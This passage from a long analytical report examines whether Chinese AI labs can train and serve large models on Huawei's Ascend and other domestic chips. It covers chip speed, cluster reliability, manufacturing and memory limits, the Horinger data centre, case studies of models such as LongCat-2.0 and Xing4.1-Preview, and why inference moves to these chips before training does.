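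This calculation is relevant to DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2, where slow links between chips were one reported problem. Tom's Hardware notes that outsiders don't know whether DeepSeek used CloudMatrix or older Ascend servers. If it used older ones, Huawei may already have fixed much of the problem with slow links.

### How failures add up

If each chip, with its share of cables and switches, fails on average once every M hours, a cluster of n chips has a failure on average every M/n hours. Liang Wenfeng estimated that a very large model would need 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s. If M were ten years (87,600 hours) for both chips, the Nvidia cluster would have a failure about every 105 minutes and the Ascend cluster about every 26 minutes.

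If each failure wastes ten minutes in lost work and restarting, the Nvidia cluster loses about 9% of its time and the Ascend cluster 28%. These figures assume that Huawei's equipment is as reliable as Nvidia's. Slower chips are still at a disadvantage because a lab needs more of them, and a failure in any one can stop the run. Operators can shorten the interruptions by keeping spare machines and saving the run's progress more often.

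Huawei's equipment may also fail more often, though no published figures show by how much. Blablová and Rahman wrote in 2025 that Chinese-made chips tended to have many defects, which made large training runs harder.

### Joining more chips together

Huawei tries to make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Eric Xu, its rotating chairman, has said that combining less advanced chips into very large systems lets the company compete with Nvidia at the system level, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods*.

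Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, with copper cables inside each rack and optical links between them. Any chip can send data to any other at the full 0.4 terabytes a second. Nvidia's comparable system, the NVL72, connects 72 Blackwell chips in one rack at 0.9 terabytes a second. Data leaving the rack slows to about 0.1 terabytes a second, so Nvidia's software is designed to keep the heaviest traffic inside. Huawei's links are slower than those inside Nvidia's rack but reach about five times as many chips, which suits a model with many experts.

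The price is power. With the figures in the table, and B200s standing in for the NVL72's chips, the comparison is:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 289,000 | 162,000 | 1.8 |
| Power for the chips alone (kilowatts) | 269 | 72 | 3.7 |

For the same amount of computing, Huawei's chips need about twice as much power as Nvidia's, and servers and optical links add more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates 170 megawatts of power for the computing equipment at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which works out at about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a CloudMatrix 384 would draw nearly 580 kilowatts.

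China has plenty of electricity, so this is a smaller handicap than it would be elsewhere. A chip that draws 1.5 kilowatts all year uses about 13,000 kilowatt-hours. At an illustrative price of six cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $800, or 4% of the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT.

The successor to CloudMatrix 384, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 of the 950DT chips. Huawei can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection at that size. It groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system, and data between distant chips must pass through shared links that can become congested. The advertised speed is how fast a chip can send data into the network, and the data may arrive more slowly. Epoch AI points out that Huawei has not published measurements of how the system performs when all its parts communicate at once.

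Huawei says the Atlas 950 has 17 times the training performance of CloudMatrix 384, according to Convequity's *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*. The Atlas 950 has 21 times as many chips, so each 950DT would do about 20% less training than a 910C in the older system. The 950DT's lower 16-bit speed could explain the whole difference, or some performance could be lost in communication between chips.

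Optical parts are another weakness, because a larger system needs more of them and each can fail. Huawei says the Atlas 960E, which it announced in September 2026, will use 5,500 new optical units in place of 48,000 conventional modules. It also limits the system to 4,096 chips, half as many as the Atlas 950.

### Output and demand in 2026

Moneycontrol, an Indian news site, reported in October 2026 that China's supply of domestic AI chips would reach 3.5 million for the year, including about a million made overseas, against demand for more than five million. The figures probably come from the Financial Times, because Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*, published the same day, cites that newspaper's report that Chinese output had doubled but still could not meet demand.

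*China's Domestic Chip Shipments To Surge To 5 Million Unites This Year* (Zafar, 2026) gives a higher count, citing an expert hosted by Deutsche Bank who expected five million domestic chips in 2026, enough to close most of the gap. The Global Times figure of two million for the first half of the year falls between the two counts if output grew in the second half. Such counts are a poor measure of how much training China could do, because a small inference card and a 950DT each count as one chip.

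Orders for Nvidia hardware are another sign that companies can't get all the computing power they want. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance ordered more than three million of a new Nvidia workstation card, the RTX Pro 5500, worth more than $35 billion at list price, according to *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says* (2026). Nvidia told customers that it could not guarantee delivery. A shortage of domestic chips would explain these orders, but so would a preference for CUDA.

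### What limits production

China struggles to make larger chips, or more of them, because export controls keep out the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. In 2025 Blablová and Rahman also reported that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre dies worked, compared with 90% at TSMC.

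Large dies suffer most. If flaws are scattered evenly, the share of dies without one is e^(−DA), where D is the number of flaws per unit of area and A is the die's area. Epoch AI takes as an example a 137-square-millimetre phone chip of which 70% work. At the same rate of flaws, the share would be

0.7^(665/137) ≈ 18% for dies of the 910C's size, and 0.7^(400/137) ≈ 35% for dies of the 950's size.

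Shrinking the die therefore doubles the share of dies that work and fits more dies on each wafer. Huawei lists versions of the 950DT with 36, 32 and 28 matrix cores, which probably lets it sell some flawed dies as well.

Huawei has to share SMIC's production lines with its rivals. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that this limited capacity is a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips.

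Epoch AI considers memory the tighter limit in 2026. Training chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build by stacking memory dies on top of one another and placing the stack right beside the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled some 13 million foreign stacks before an American ban took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output for 2026 shows how memory determines which chips it can make:

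| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling figures are speculative, but the total of 1.5 million chips matches what Huawei reportedly expects to ship. Half of these chips are 950PRs, which Huawei designed to process users' prompts and whose memory is less than half as fast as the 950DT's. The other 750,000 are better suited to training. On paper, they equal about 490,000 H100s, or 200,000 B200s, to be shared among all customers in the country.

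Huawei's chips for 2026 total about 880,000 H100-equivalents, a measure that converts each chip's theoretical speed into a number of H100s, while Nvidia's total 23 million. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that the gap is roughly 25-fold, because Nvidia makes about four times as many chips and each is about seven times as fast. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. An article published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues against looser export controls on the grounds that three million imported H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

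### One large site, and what a training run needs

National totals don't show how many chips a lab could use together. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI sites from satellite images. They worked out how much heat the cooling equipment on each roof could remove, and from that how much power the machines inside could use. They then assumed each building was filled with the chips Huawei was selling about four months before it opened.

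Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The estimate is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is only an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. A fourth building, which they expected to open in December 2026, would bring Horinger to the equivalent of 104,000 H100s.

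Yet Horinger is large enough to train any of the Chinese models in this comparison. Unemployment Labs' best estimate for Kimi K3 is 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips. Each is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so together they match 6,600 to 9,900 Ascend 910Cs on paper. Even if Ascend chips ran so much further below their rated speed that the lab needed twice as many, 20,000 would be enough, which is less than a fifth of the 910Cs at Horinger.

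A national shortage therefore can't by itself explain why Moonshot did not train K3 on Ascend. A company with enough money and Huawei's cooperation could have found the chips for one run. Scarcity still affects a lab indirectly, because the final run is a small part of the computing it needs for a new model, other companies want the same chips, and many of the chips at Horinger are probably busy serving Huawei's cloud customers.

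### The next chips

Huawei originally planned the Ascend 960 for the end of 2027, with twice the speed of the 950. According to Tom's Hardware, the planned chip would perform 2,000 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision and have 288 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second. In September 2026, Huawei moved the training version, the 960DT, up to the first quarter of 2027.

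If Huawei keeps to this schedule, the 960DT will match the H100's 8-bit speed about five years after the H100 came out, and will have larger and faster memory than the B200. Based on specifications, a lab would then have little reason to choose a Hopper chip over the 960DT, but a Blackwell chip would still be more than twice as fast.

Huawei may struggle to achieve the doubling in volume production. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 with the same process as the 950, so Huawei would need larger dies or more of them in each chip. A smaller share of larger dies work, and every extra die uses more of SMIC's capacity. The 960 also needs twice as much HBM per chip as the 950DT.

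Alibaba has launched the Zhenwu V900, which Moneycontrol says is touted as China's most advanced domestic AI chip. It is hard to judge how useful the chip would be for training without figures for its speed, memory and links to other chips. Even a good design would add to China's supply only if Alibaba can find manufacturing capacity and memory that Huawei and others are not already using.

### If software were the only obstacle

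If software were the only obstacle, a lab that had ported all its code would have no reason to keep using Nvidia chips. DeepSeek comes closest to that position, with Huawei's help and its own software for Ascend, yet its V4 model still shows a trace of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Western chips still generated most of DeepSeek's output for users, even though inference is much easier to port than training. The slower speed and short supply of Chinese chips would explain that better than software alone.

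DeepSeek had not finished porting its training code to Huawei's chips, and perhaps no lab ever does, since each new model design needs new kernels. When DeepSeek tried to train R2 on those chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, according to Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware suggests that DeepSeek may have started working with CANN, Huawei's software for programming the chips, only a few months earlier. More time might have solved the problem, as one would expect if software was the main cause.

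Even with perfect software, Huawei's 950DT would be much slower than Nvidia's Blackwell B200. Better code can bring a chip closer to its theoretical speed but can't raise that speed, and the B200's theoretical speed is more than four times the 950DT's.

A chip with a quarter of the speed would still be a good choice if it cost a quarter as much and the lab could buy as many as it wanted. But buyers of the latest Chinese chips wait more than a year, and in September 2026 Huawei said it would hold back from a full expansion abroad because demand at home was so high. As long as Huawei sells every Ascend chip it can make, easier porting would lengthen the queue without increasing the number of chips in use.

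Software can still determine how buyers use the chips they get. A company that owns both Ascend and Nvidia chips will give each the work it does best, and immature training software is a good reason to use Ascend for inference and keep Nvidia for pre-training. So software may be what keeps pre-training on Nvidia even when there is a long queue for Ascend chips, but the queue shows that software is not the only thing limiting Ascend's spread.

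DeepSeek may soon provide a better test. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) mentions a reported plan to install 160,000 of the 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half of Epoch AI's estimate for the chip's 2026 output, and four-fifths of the number Liang thought a very large model would need. If DeepSeek gets these chips and still pre-trains its next model on Nvidia's, a shortage of Ascend chips will not be the reason.

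## Models trained on Chinese chips

Several developers say they have trained models on Chinese chips, and DeepSeek reportedly tried and gave up. Their experience can show whether the obstacles to leaving Nvidia are impossible to overcome or only expensive to overcome. The cases differ greatly in size and in how much of the training was done on Chinese chips, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

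| Model | Developer | Chips | Stage of training | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 (2025, abandoned) | DeepSeek | Ascend 910 series, number unknown | Unclear | The Financial Times |
| Pangu Ultra (2025) | Huawei | 8,192 Ascend | All | Huawei |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) | Huawei | About 6,000 Ascend | All | Huawei |
| GLM-Image (January 2026) | Zhipu | Ascend | All, but from an older starting model | Zhipu |
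| BitCPM-CANN (2026) | ModelBest | Probably Ascend | Unclear | South China Morning Post |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, retrained (June 2026) | Huawei and a Shenzhen institute | At least 1,000 Ascend 910C | Post-training | Shenzhen's government |
| LongCat-2.0 (June 2026) | Meituan | About 50,000, maker undisclosed | All | Meituan |
| Xing4.1-Preview (December 2026) | China Telecom | 8,192 Ascend 910C | Pre-training, probably all | China Telecom and Huawei |
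| Seed-OSS series | ByteDance | Chinese, make unknown | Pre-training | Global Times |

### DeepSeek's failed run

Everything known about DeepSeek's attempt to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips comes from an August 2025 Financial Times report. Tom's Hardware points out that DeepSeek did not confirm it. DeepSeek reportedly went back to Nvidia chips for training because of unstable performance, slow links between the Ascend chips and shortcomings in Huawei's CANN software. According to the report, it planned to use Ascend chips for inference.

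It is unclear which stage of training failed. DeepSeek had made R1 by training its existing V3 model with reinforcement learning. If it planned R2 the same way, the failed run may have been post-training, which would make it poor evidence about pre-training. Reinforcement learning also has its own difficulties, because the system has to keep generating answers with a model that changes during training.

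The chips cannot have been wholly unsuitable for training. By then Huawei's own engineers had already trained two very large models on Ascend.

### Huawei's Pangu models

*Pangu Ultra* (2025), a technical report from Huawei, describes a model with 135 billion parameters that the company pre-trained on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascend chips. The model is dense, which means that every token uses all the parameters. Pre-training therefore took about

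6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations,

three times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Huawei reports a utilisation of just over 50%. Dense models are the easiest case for Ascend, because they consist mostly of large matrix multiplications and the chips don't have to send tokens to different experts.

Most leading Chinese models are mixtures of experts, and Huawei did less well with these. It reached a utilisation of 30% on about 6,000 chips with a 718-billion-parameter model, according to *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). After simulating many designs, Huawei's engineers chose small experts, with few active at a time, to reduce the load on memory and links. They also chose matrix sizes that would keep the cube units busy. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that they later raised utilisation for a smaller model by 35% relative to their earlier method, partly by dividing each group of experts between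 only two chips.

Huawei sells the chips, so it stands to gain from these results. It also said that Pangu Ultra MoE performed about as well as DeepSeek's R1, which was then four months old. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had derived Pangu Pro MoE from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which Huawei denied. If the group was right, Pangu Pro MoE was not pre-trained from scratch on Ascend. The allegation did not cover the two larger models.

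The Pangu reports are still good evidence that Huawei's chips could be used to train a large model in early 2025. They are weaker evidence that an outside lab could have done the same, since Huawei's engineers knew the chips better than anyone and could design the model for them. DeepSeek, by contrast, had designed its models around Nvidia's chips.

### Smaller models and post-training

In January 2026, Zhipu released GLM-Image, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The company said it had trained the model on Huawei's chips (Cryptopolitan, *China Telecom touts country-first AI models based on MoE architecture*, 2026). GLM-Image has about 16 billion parameters, a small fraction of the number in Zhipu's main language models. The part that interprets the description started from GLM-4-9B, a 2025 language model, so GLM-Image inherited some pre-training that Zhipu may have done on other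 chips.

There is less evidence about ModelBest's BitCPM-CANN. Shen covered it in June 2026 in the article on five models trained on local chips, and the model's name suggests that ModelBest used Huawei's CANN software. ModelBest specialises in small models that can run on a phone. Its earlier BitCPM models stored each weight as one of three values, which saves memory. A small model can be useful, but training one does little to test a cluster, because it needs few chips and they exchange little data.

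Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro was a far bigger job. A group including Huawei trained the model further on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to the Shenzhen city government, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The training was "full-parameter", meaning that it could change any of the model's 1.6 trillion weights. Engineers often save computing power by leaving the existing weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones.

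Much of the difficulty comes from limited memory. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weight, gradient and optimizer state. For 1.6 trillion parameters, that comes to about 26 terabytes, the entire memory of 200 910Cs, before the system has processed any text. The Shenzhen institute's report, *SLAI T-Rex*, lists severe memory pressure, time lost to communication, and inefficient kernels among the main problems.

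The group started from DeepSeek's published weights, so most of the model's ability came from DeepSeek's pre-training. DeepSeek probably did that pre-training on Nvidia chips, since the weights contain a trace of Nvidia's Blackwell hardware. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, presented the project as an advance but reported that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

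### LongCat-2.0

Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is the largest model on the list that its developer says was trained from start to finish on Chinese chips. The company announced it on 30 June 2026 as the first trillion-parameter model trained and run entirely on a 50,000-chip Chinese cluster, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. The cluster's size is important to that claim because China Telecom had already reported training a model with over a trillion parameters on Ascend chips in December 2025.

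Meituan does not disclose who made the chips. Its Hugging Face description of the model, *LongCat-2.0*, refers only to "AI ASIC superpods", without naming a company or country. Many outsiders assume that the chips are Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. The blog xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, attributes this assumption to technical clues such as 64 gigabytes of memory per die, which would match the 910C's total of 128 gigabytes across two dies. Neither Meituan nor Huawei has confirmed it.

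The number of chips is also uncertain. When Meituan released a preview in April, on the same day as DeepSeek's V4, GMT8 Press cited unnamed sources who put the number at 50,000 to 60,000 cards. Shen's remark about the lack of top models pre-trained on domestic chips came after this preview but two weeks before Meituan's formal announcement, which may be why Shen did not count LongCat as an exception.

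Meituan has published enough figures for a rough check. LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them per token, and Meituan pre-trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. The work comes to at least

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations,

about the same as for Pangu Ultra. If the chips were 910Cs with a utilisation of 30%, the run would need about 12 million chip-hours, or ten days on 50,000 chips.

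Meituan's current description says pre-training took "millions of accelerator-days", but a copy from 30 June says "accelerator-hours". Millions of hours would be possible only if "millions" meant something like ten million. Two million accelerator-days would occupy 50,000 chips for 40 days, a more usual length for such a run, but would imply that the 910Cs' utilisation was only about 8%, or 16% if Meituan counts each of a chip's two dies as an accelerator. These percentages are somewhat too low, because the six-operations rule omits most of attention's computation, and Meituan trained the model on hundreds of billions of tokens in texts up to a million tokens long.

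DeepSeek-V3, trained on Nvidia H800s, took about 111,000 chip-days to do a third as much arithmetic as LongCat. If the newer wording is right, LongCat needed at least 18 times as many chip-days for three times the arithmetic. The recurring cost of training on these chips would then be much higher than the 50% in the August estimate, and Meituan could have done the run only because it had a great many chips. If the older wording is right, the run may have been almost as efficient as DeepSeek's. One word in a model description is too little evidence to decide which is right.

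Meituan also says that pre-training finished without rollbacks or irrecoverable loss spikes. The loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and when it jumps and doesn't come back down, engineers have to return to an earlier saved copy of the model. Avoiding this over 35 trillion tokens suggests that the chips' arithmetic was reliable. Meituan gives no figures for how often chips broke down or how much time it lost as a result.

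No independent source has confirmed Meituan's account, though Unemployment Labs found no trace of Nvidia in the model's weights. Meituan had less reason than Huawei to exaggerate how well Chinese chips work, because it doesn't sell chips, but it may have wanted credit for a national first.

### Xing4.1-Preview

China Telecom, a state-owned telephone company, has published far more about how it trained its model. It trained the previous generation, TeleChat3, on 15 trillion tokens using Huawei's older Ascend 910B chips, according to RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware*. Cryptopolitan reported that the TeleChat3 models scored below OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on several benchmarks.

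China Telecom made the weights of Xing4.1-Preview available in late November 2026 and formally launched the model on 4 December, according to 谭's *中国电信Xing4.1-Preview* (2026). The model has 285 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. China Telecom's technical report, *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), states that pre-training ran on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards with MindSpore, Huawei's framework. Huawei gives the same number in 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026). For post-training, the technical report describes separate groups of devices for generating answers and for updating the model, but doesn't name their make. Chinese news accounts say that China Telecom used Ascend chips throughout.

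#### Fitting the model to the chip

China Telecom's engineers chose the model's shape with the 910C's weaknesses in mind. The chip's cube units multiply matrices quickly, but its vector units and memory are relatively slow. Every layer adds work for those slower parts, such as normalising numbers and assigning tokens to experts. Using fewer, wider layers leaves a larger share of the work to the cube units.

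| | Deeper design | Wider design (chosen) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 60 | 45 |
| Width of each expert | 1,536 | 2,048 |
| Experts per token in each layer | 6 | 8 |
| Training speed | Baseline | About 10% faster |

The two designs have the same amount of expert weight, since 60 × 1,536 and 45 × 2,048 both equal 92,160. Each token passes through about 360 experts in both. But the experts in the shallower design are a third wider, so the chips do a third more expert arithmetic per token and still finish sooner. *TeleChat to Xing4* states that the change preserved the model's quality but gives no test scores for the deeper design. Another lab would want those scores before redesigning its own model to suit Huawei's chip.

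#### Where the 15% to 30% came from

The engineers gained more by reorganising the training system. One common way to fit a large model into memory is pipeline parallelism, in which each group of chips holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next group. With four groups and a batch cut into eight pieces, the last group waits three turns for its first piece. Each group is idle for three turns out of 11, or 27% of the time.

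China Telecom got rid of the pipeline. It uses Huawei's SuperPoDs, in which fast links connect hundreds of chips. Each chip in a pod stores a slice of every layer and fetches the rest of a layer from the other chips just before running it. Together, the chips in a pod hold a complete model, so only the corrections have to cross the slower links between pods.

On a test cluster of 1,024 chips, the engineers measured how long one training step took:

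| Change | Before (seconds) | After (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the pipeline | 36.4 | 31.8 |
| Stop several chips from repeating the same part of the weight update | 31.8 | 28.9 |
| Keep the results of slow operations instead of computing them again | 28.9 | 26.9 |
| Finish part of the sparse attention's backward pass early | 28.9 | 24.5 |

The engineers tested the last two changes separately, so both start from the same 28.9 seconds. Based on these times, removing the pipeline made training 14% faster, although the report's abstract gives 16.1%.

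On the full cluster, the servers' CPUs also caused delays. They send work to the Ascend chips, and when another program interrupts them, one chip starts late and thousands of others wait for it. Reserving CPU cores for training raised speed by 1% to 2% on 512 chips and by 5% to 10% on 8,192, where the gain was equivalent to adding several hundred chips.

Chi and Xu attribute the overall gain of 15% to 30% to changes in both the training system and the model. *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, attributes it to the training system alone. The article's account fits the numbers better, since removing the pipeline and reserving processor cores together give roughly 20% to 28%. The 10% from the wider design would be in addition to that.

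All these percentages are relative to China Telecom's own earlier set-up on Ascend. Several of the changes would also speed up training on Nvidia chips, where pipelines leave chips idle for the same reason, so a 30% gain doesn't mean Ascend is 30% closer to Nvidia.

#### Efficiency and reliability

According to 量子位, China Telecom's team said in a live broadcast in November that its Ascend 910Cs had at first achieved 60% of what Nvidia chips of equal computing power would, and that tuning had raised training efficiency to 93%. If both figures are relative to Nvidia chips, a lab would need only about 8% more theoretical computing power on Ascend than on Nvidia. Tech Buzz China estimated that it would need 60% to 100% more on the newer Ascend 950DT.

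The technical report does not settle the question, because it gives neither the utilisation nor the token count for the main run. Its test runs are hard to compare with other training runs. In the fastest, each chip processed about 170 tokens a second, compared with about 1,500 for each H800 that trained DeepSeek-V3. But China Telecom's tests used texts of 262,144 tokens, while DeepSeek mostly trained V3 on texts of about 4,000. In one layer that the engineers profiled, sparse attention and the selection of earlier tokens took almost two-thirds of the computing time.

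The broadcast also provided some of the few public figures on the reliability of a large Ascend cluster. When China Telecom first started its cluster of some 10,000 cards, it was available for useful work only 81.8% of the time, so it lost more than four hours a day. 云鹏 (2026) reports in *国芯训国模，真交卷了* that the two companies' engineers found over 150 hidden faults before handing the cluster over and eventually raised availability to 99.1%. 量子位 gives a lower figure of over 96%, and adds that recovery from a fault now takes minutes instead of three hours. The team compared this with about 90% for the 16,000 Nvidia chips on which Meta trained an earlier Llama model. A lab new to Ascend should probably expect low availability at first and a long period of repairs, unless Huawei can pass on what it learned.

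China Telecom is training a model with over a trillion parameters on Ascend and has run into problems that the 285-billion-parameter model did not have. At one point the larger model had a lower loss but did worse on tests. 量子位 reports that this happened because the training software and the software that runs the model gave slightly different results. Engineers had tolerated the same mismatch in the smaller model, but they had to go through the larger one layer by layer until the two programs agreed to within 0.00000008. Text that had been harmless before also caused sudden jumps in the loss. A lab that has successfully trained one model on Ascend may therefore still face months of work on the next.

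### Seed-OSS

ByteDance's Seed-OSS series would be an important case if the evidence were stronger. Chi and Xu report in the Global Times that Seed, ByteDance's AI research division, confirmed it had completed the pre-training on Chinese chips to gain experience for larger runs. They do not name the chip or say how many ByteDance used, and the Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in good news about Chinese technology.

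The size of the run depends on which Seed-OSS model the report refers to. The first in the series, Seed-OSS-36B, came out in August 2025 with 36 billion parameters, and ByteDance said it was trained on 12 trillion tokens. That would take about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, four-fifths of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. ByteDance has access to a great deal of Nvidia computing power, so if it chose Chinese chips for a run of this size, it must have thought the experience of using them was worth the extra effort. ByteDance's best models are closed, and the report about Seed-OSS doesn't cover them.

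### How the models compare with Nvidia-trained ones

Meituan compares LongCat-2.0 only with American models. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing faults in real software projects, it scores 59.5, compared with 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA-diamond, a test of difficult science questions, it scores 88.9, below all five American models in Meituan's table, which score 91.3 to 94.3.

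Meituan also gives a score for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test that covers several programming languages. Wizwand's online leaderboard *Agentic Coding on SWE-bench Multilingual (pass@1)* has scores from May 2026 for Chinese rivals on that test. SuperCLUE, a Chinese testing organisation, compared Xing4.1-Preview with several models in November.

| Test | Model trained on Chinese chips | Other Chinese models |
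|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual (software faults) | LongCat-2.0: 77.3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 73.3; Qwen3.5: 69.3 |
| SuperCLUE, agent tasks | Xing4.1-Preview: 96.2 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: 96.6; GLM-5.3-Flash: 96.6 |
| SuperCLUE, coding | Xing4.1-Preview: 73.3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (July version): 63.3 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the most useful comparison because it shows traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and is nearly the same size as China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview, with 284 billion parameters against 285 billion. Xing4.1-Preview scores ten points higher on coding, but it came out four months after the version of V4-Flash it beat, which is a long time in this field. LongCat-2.0's lead over V4-Flash is less impressive, because LongCat is more than five times as large and Meituan measured LongCat's score in its own test set-up.

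The results on agent tasks are so close to 100 that the test can hardly separate the best models. A broader trial might also produce different results. 云鹏 tried Xing4.1-Preview on five office and programming tasks and found that it planned well but was less dependable at keeping small details consistent across several long documents.

The table has no scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two of the strongest Chinese models with a Blackwell trace. The scores suggest that developers can train good models on Chinese chips, at about the level of the smaller models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, but they don't show that anyone has matched the best models. If LongCat or Xing did fall short of Kimi, the chips might not be the reason. Data and research skill also make a large difference, and Meituan, which develops LongCat, released its first model only in 2025.

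### Which companies have managed it

Large-scale pre-training on Chinese chips has been possible since at least the spring of 2025. Huawei and China Telecom have described their training runs in detail, and Meituan has released a model with no detectable trace of Nvidia. According to 量子位, Huawei said in September 2026 that developers had trained more than 40 models on Ascend with CANN, though that count may include small models.

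Most of these developers had advantages that Moonshot or MiniMax would lack. Huawei trained on its own chips. China Telecom had worked with Huawei on four generations of models over three years, and the two are now developing the next version of MindSpore together. Meituan is the closest to an ordinary customer, and it says it had about 50,000 chips.

Companies also have more reason to publicise a success than a failure. DeepSeek's failed run became known only through the press, and other labs may have given up without it becoming public. The published cases therefore can't show how likely a new attempt is to succeed. They also don't show how much an attempt costs, since none of the developers has trained the same model on both makes of chip and published the costs.

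A more telling case may be under way at Alibaba. 第一财经 reported in a headline on 19 November that Qwen was already training its next model on T-Head's chips. If the report is right, Alibaba would be the first established leading lab to move a main model's training to Chinese chips, although it too would be using its own product. If it publishes the weights, outsiders can at least check them for signs that Nvidia chips were still used.

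## Why running models moves to Chinese chips before training does

After DeepSeek reportedly gave up training R2 on Ascend chips in 2025, it planned to keep using them for inference. By December 2026 it was serving one of its newest models, V4.1-Flash, to large numbers of users on Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Inference is easier to move than training because it needs less memory, smaller groups of chips and less new software.

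### What inference leaves out

Training uses a forward pass to make predictions, a backward pass to compute gradients, and then an update to the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass, so the chips don't have to store gradients or optimizer state. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at two bytes each would fit in the memory of 39 Ascend 950DTs. A common training method uses 16 bytes per parameter, which would take 311 of these chips.

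A training system also has to keep the intermediate results of every layer until the backward pass has used them. During inference, the chips can discard most of these results immediately. They cache only the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new token. The cache can become very large for long texts, but DeepSeek designed V4's attention to compress it. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) puts the saving at a factor of 50 for texts of a million tokens.

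Smaller groups of chips break down less often. Huawei's published profile of V4-Flash on the 950DT used 16 devices, while China Telecom pre-trained Xing4.1-Preview on 8,192. If each chip fails on average once in ten years, a group of 16 has a failure about every 228 days and a cluster of 8,192 about every 11 hours. A failure in the large cluster can stop the whole training run, while a failure in the small group interrupts the requests it was handling, which the operator can send to another copy of the model.

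Slow chips are also less of a handicap in inference than in training. A model first processes the user's prompt, a phase called prefill, and can handle many tokens at once. It then generates its answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. For each new token, the chips have to read the weights from memory again, so memory bandwidth often limits decoding more than computing speed does. Reading 100 gigabytes of weights takes 25 milliseconds on a 950DT and 12.5 on Nvidia's B200. The 950DT is therefore about half as fast at this step, though it has less than a quarter of the B200's computing speed.

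Finally, engineers have fewer kernels to port, because they can leave out the backward pass, which caused so much trouble when the Shenzhen institute trained V4-Pro on Ascend. The experience of AMD, Nvidia's American competitor, suggests how long an inference port can take. When V4-Pro came out in April 2026, it ran on AMD's MI355X chip at only one or two tokens per second per user, according to Shan and colleagues. In under a month, AMD's engineers made it more than 100 times as fast by replacing generic PyTorch code with proper kernels.

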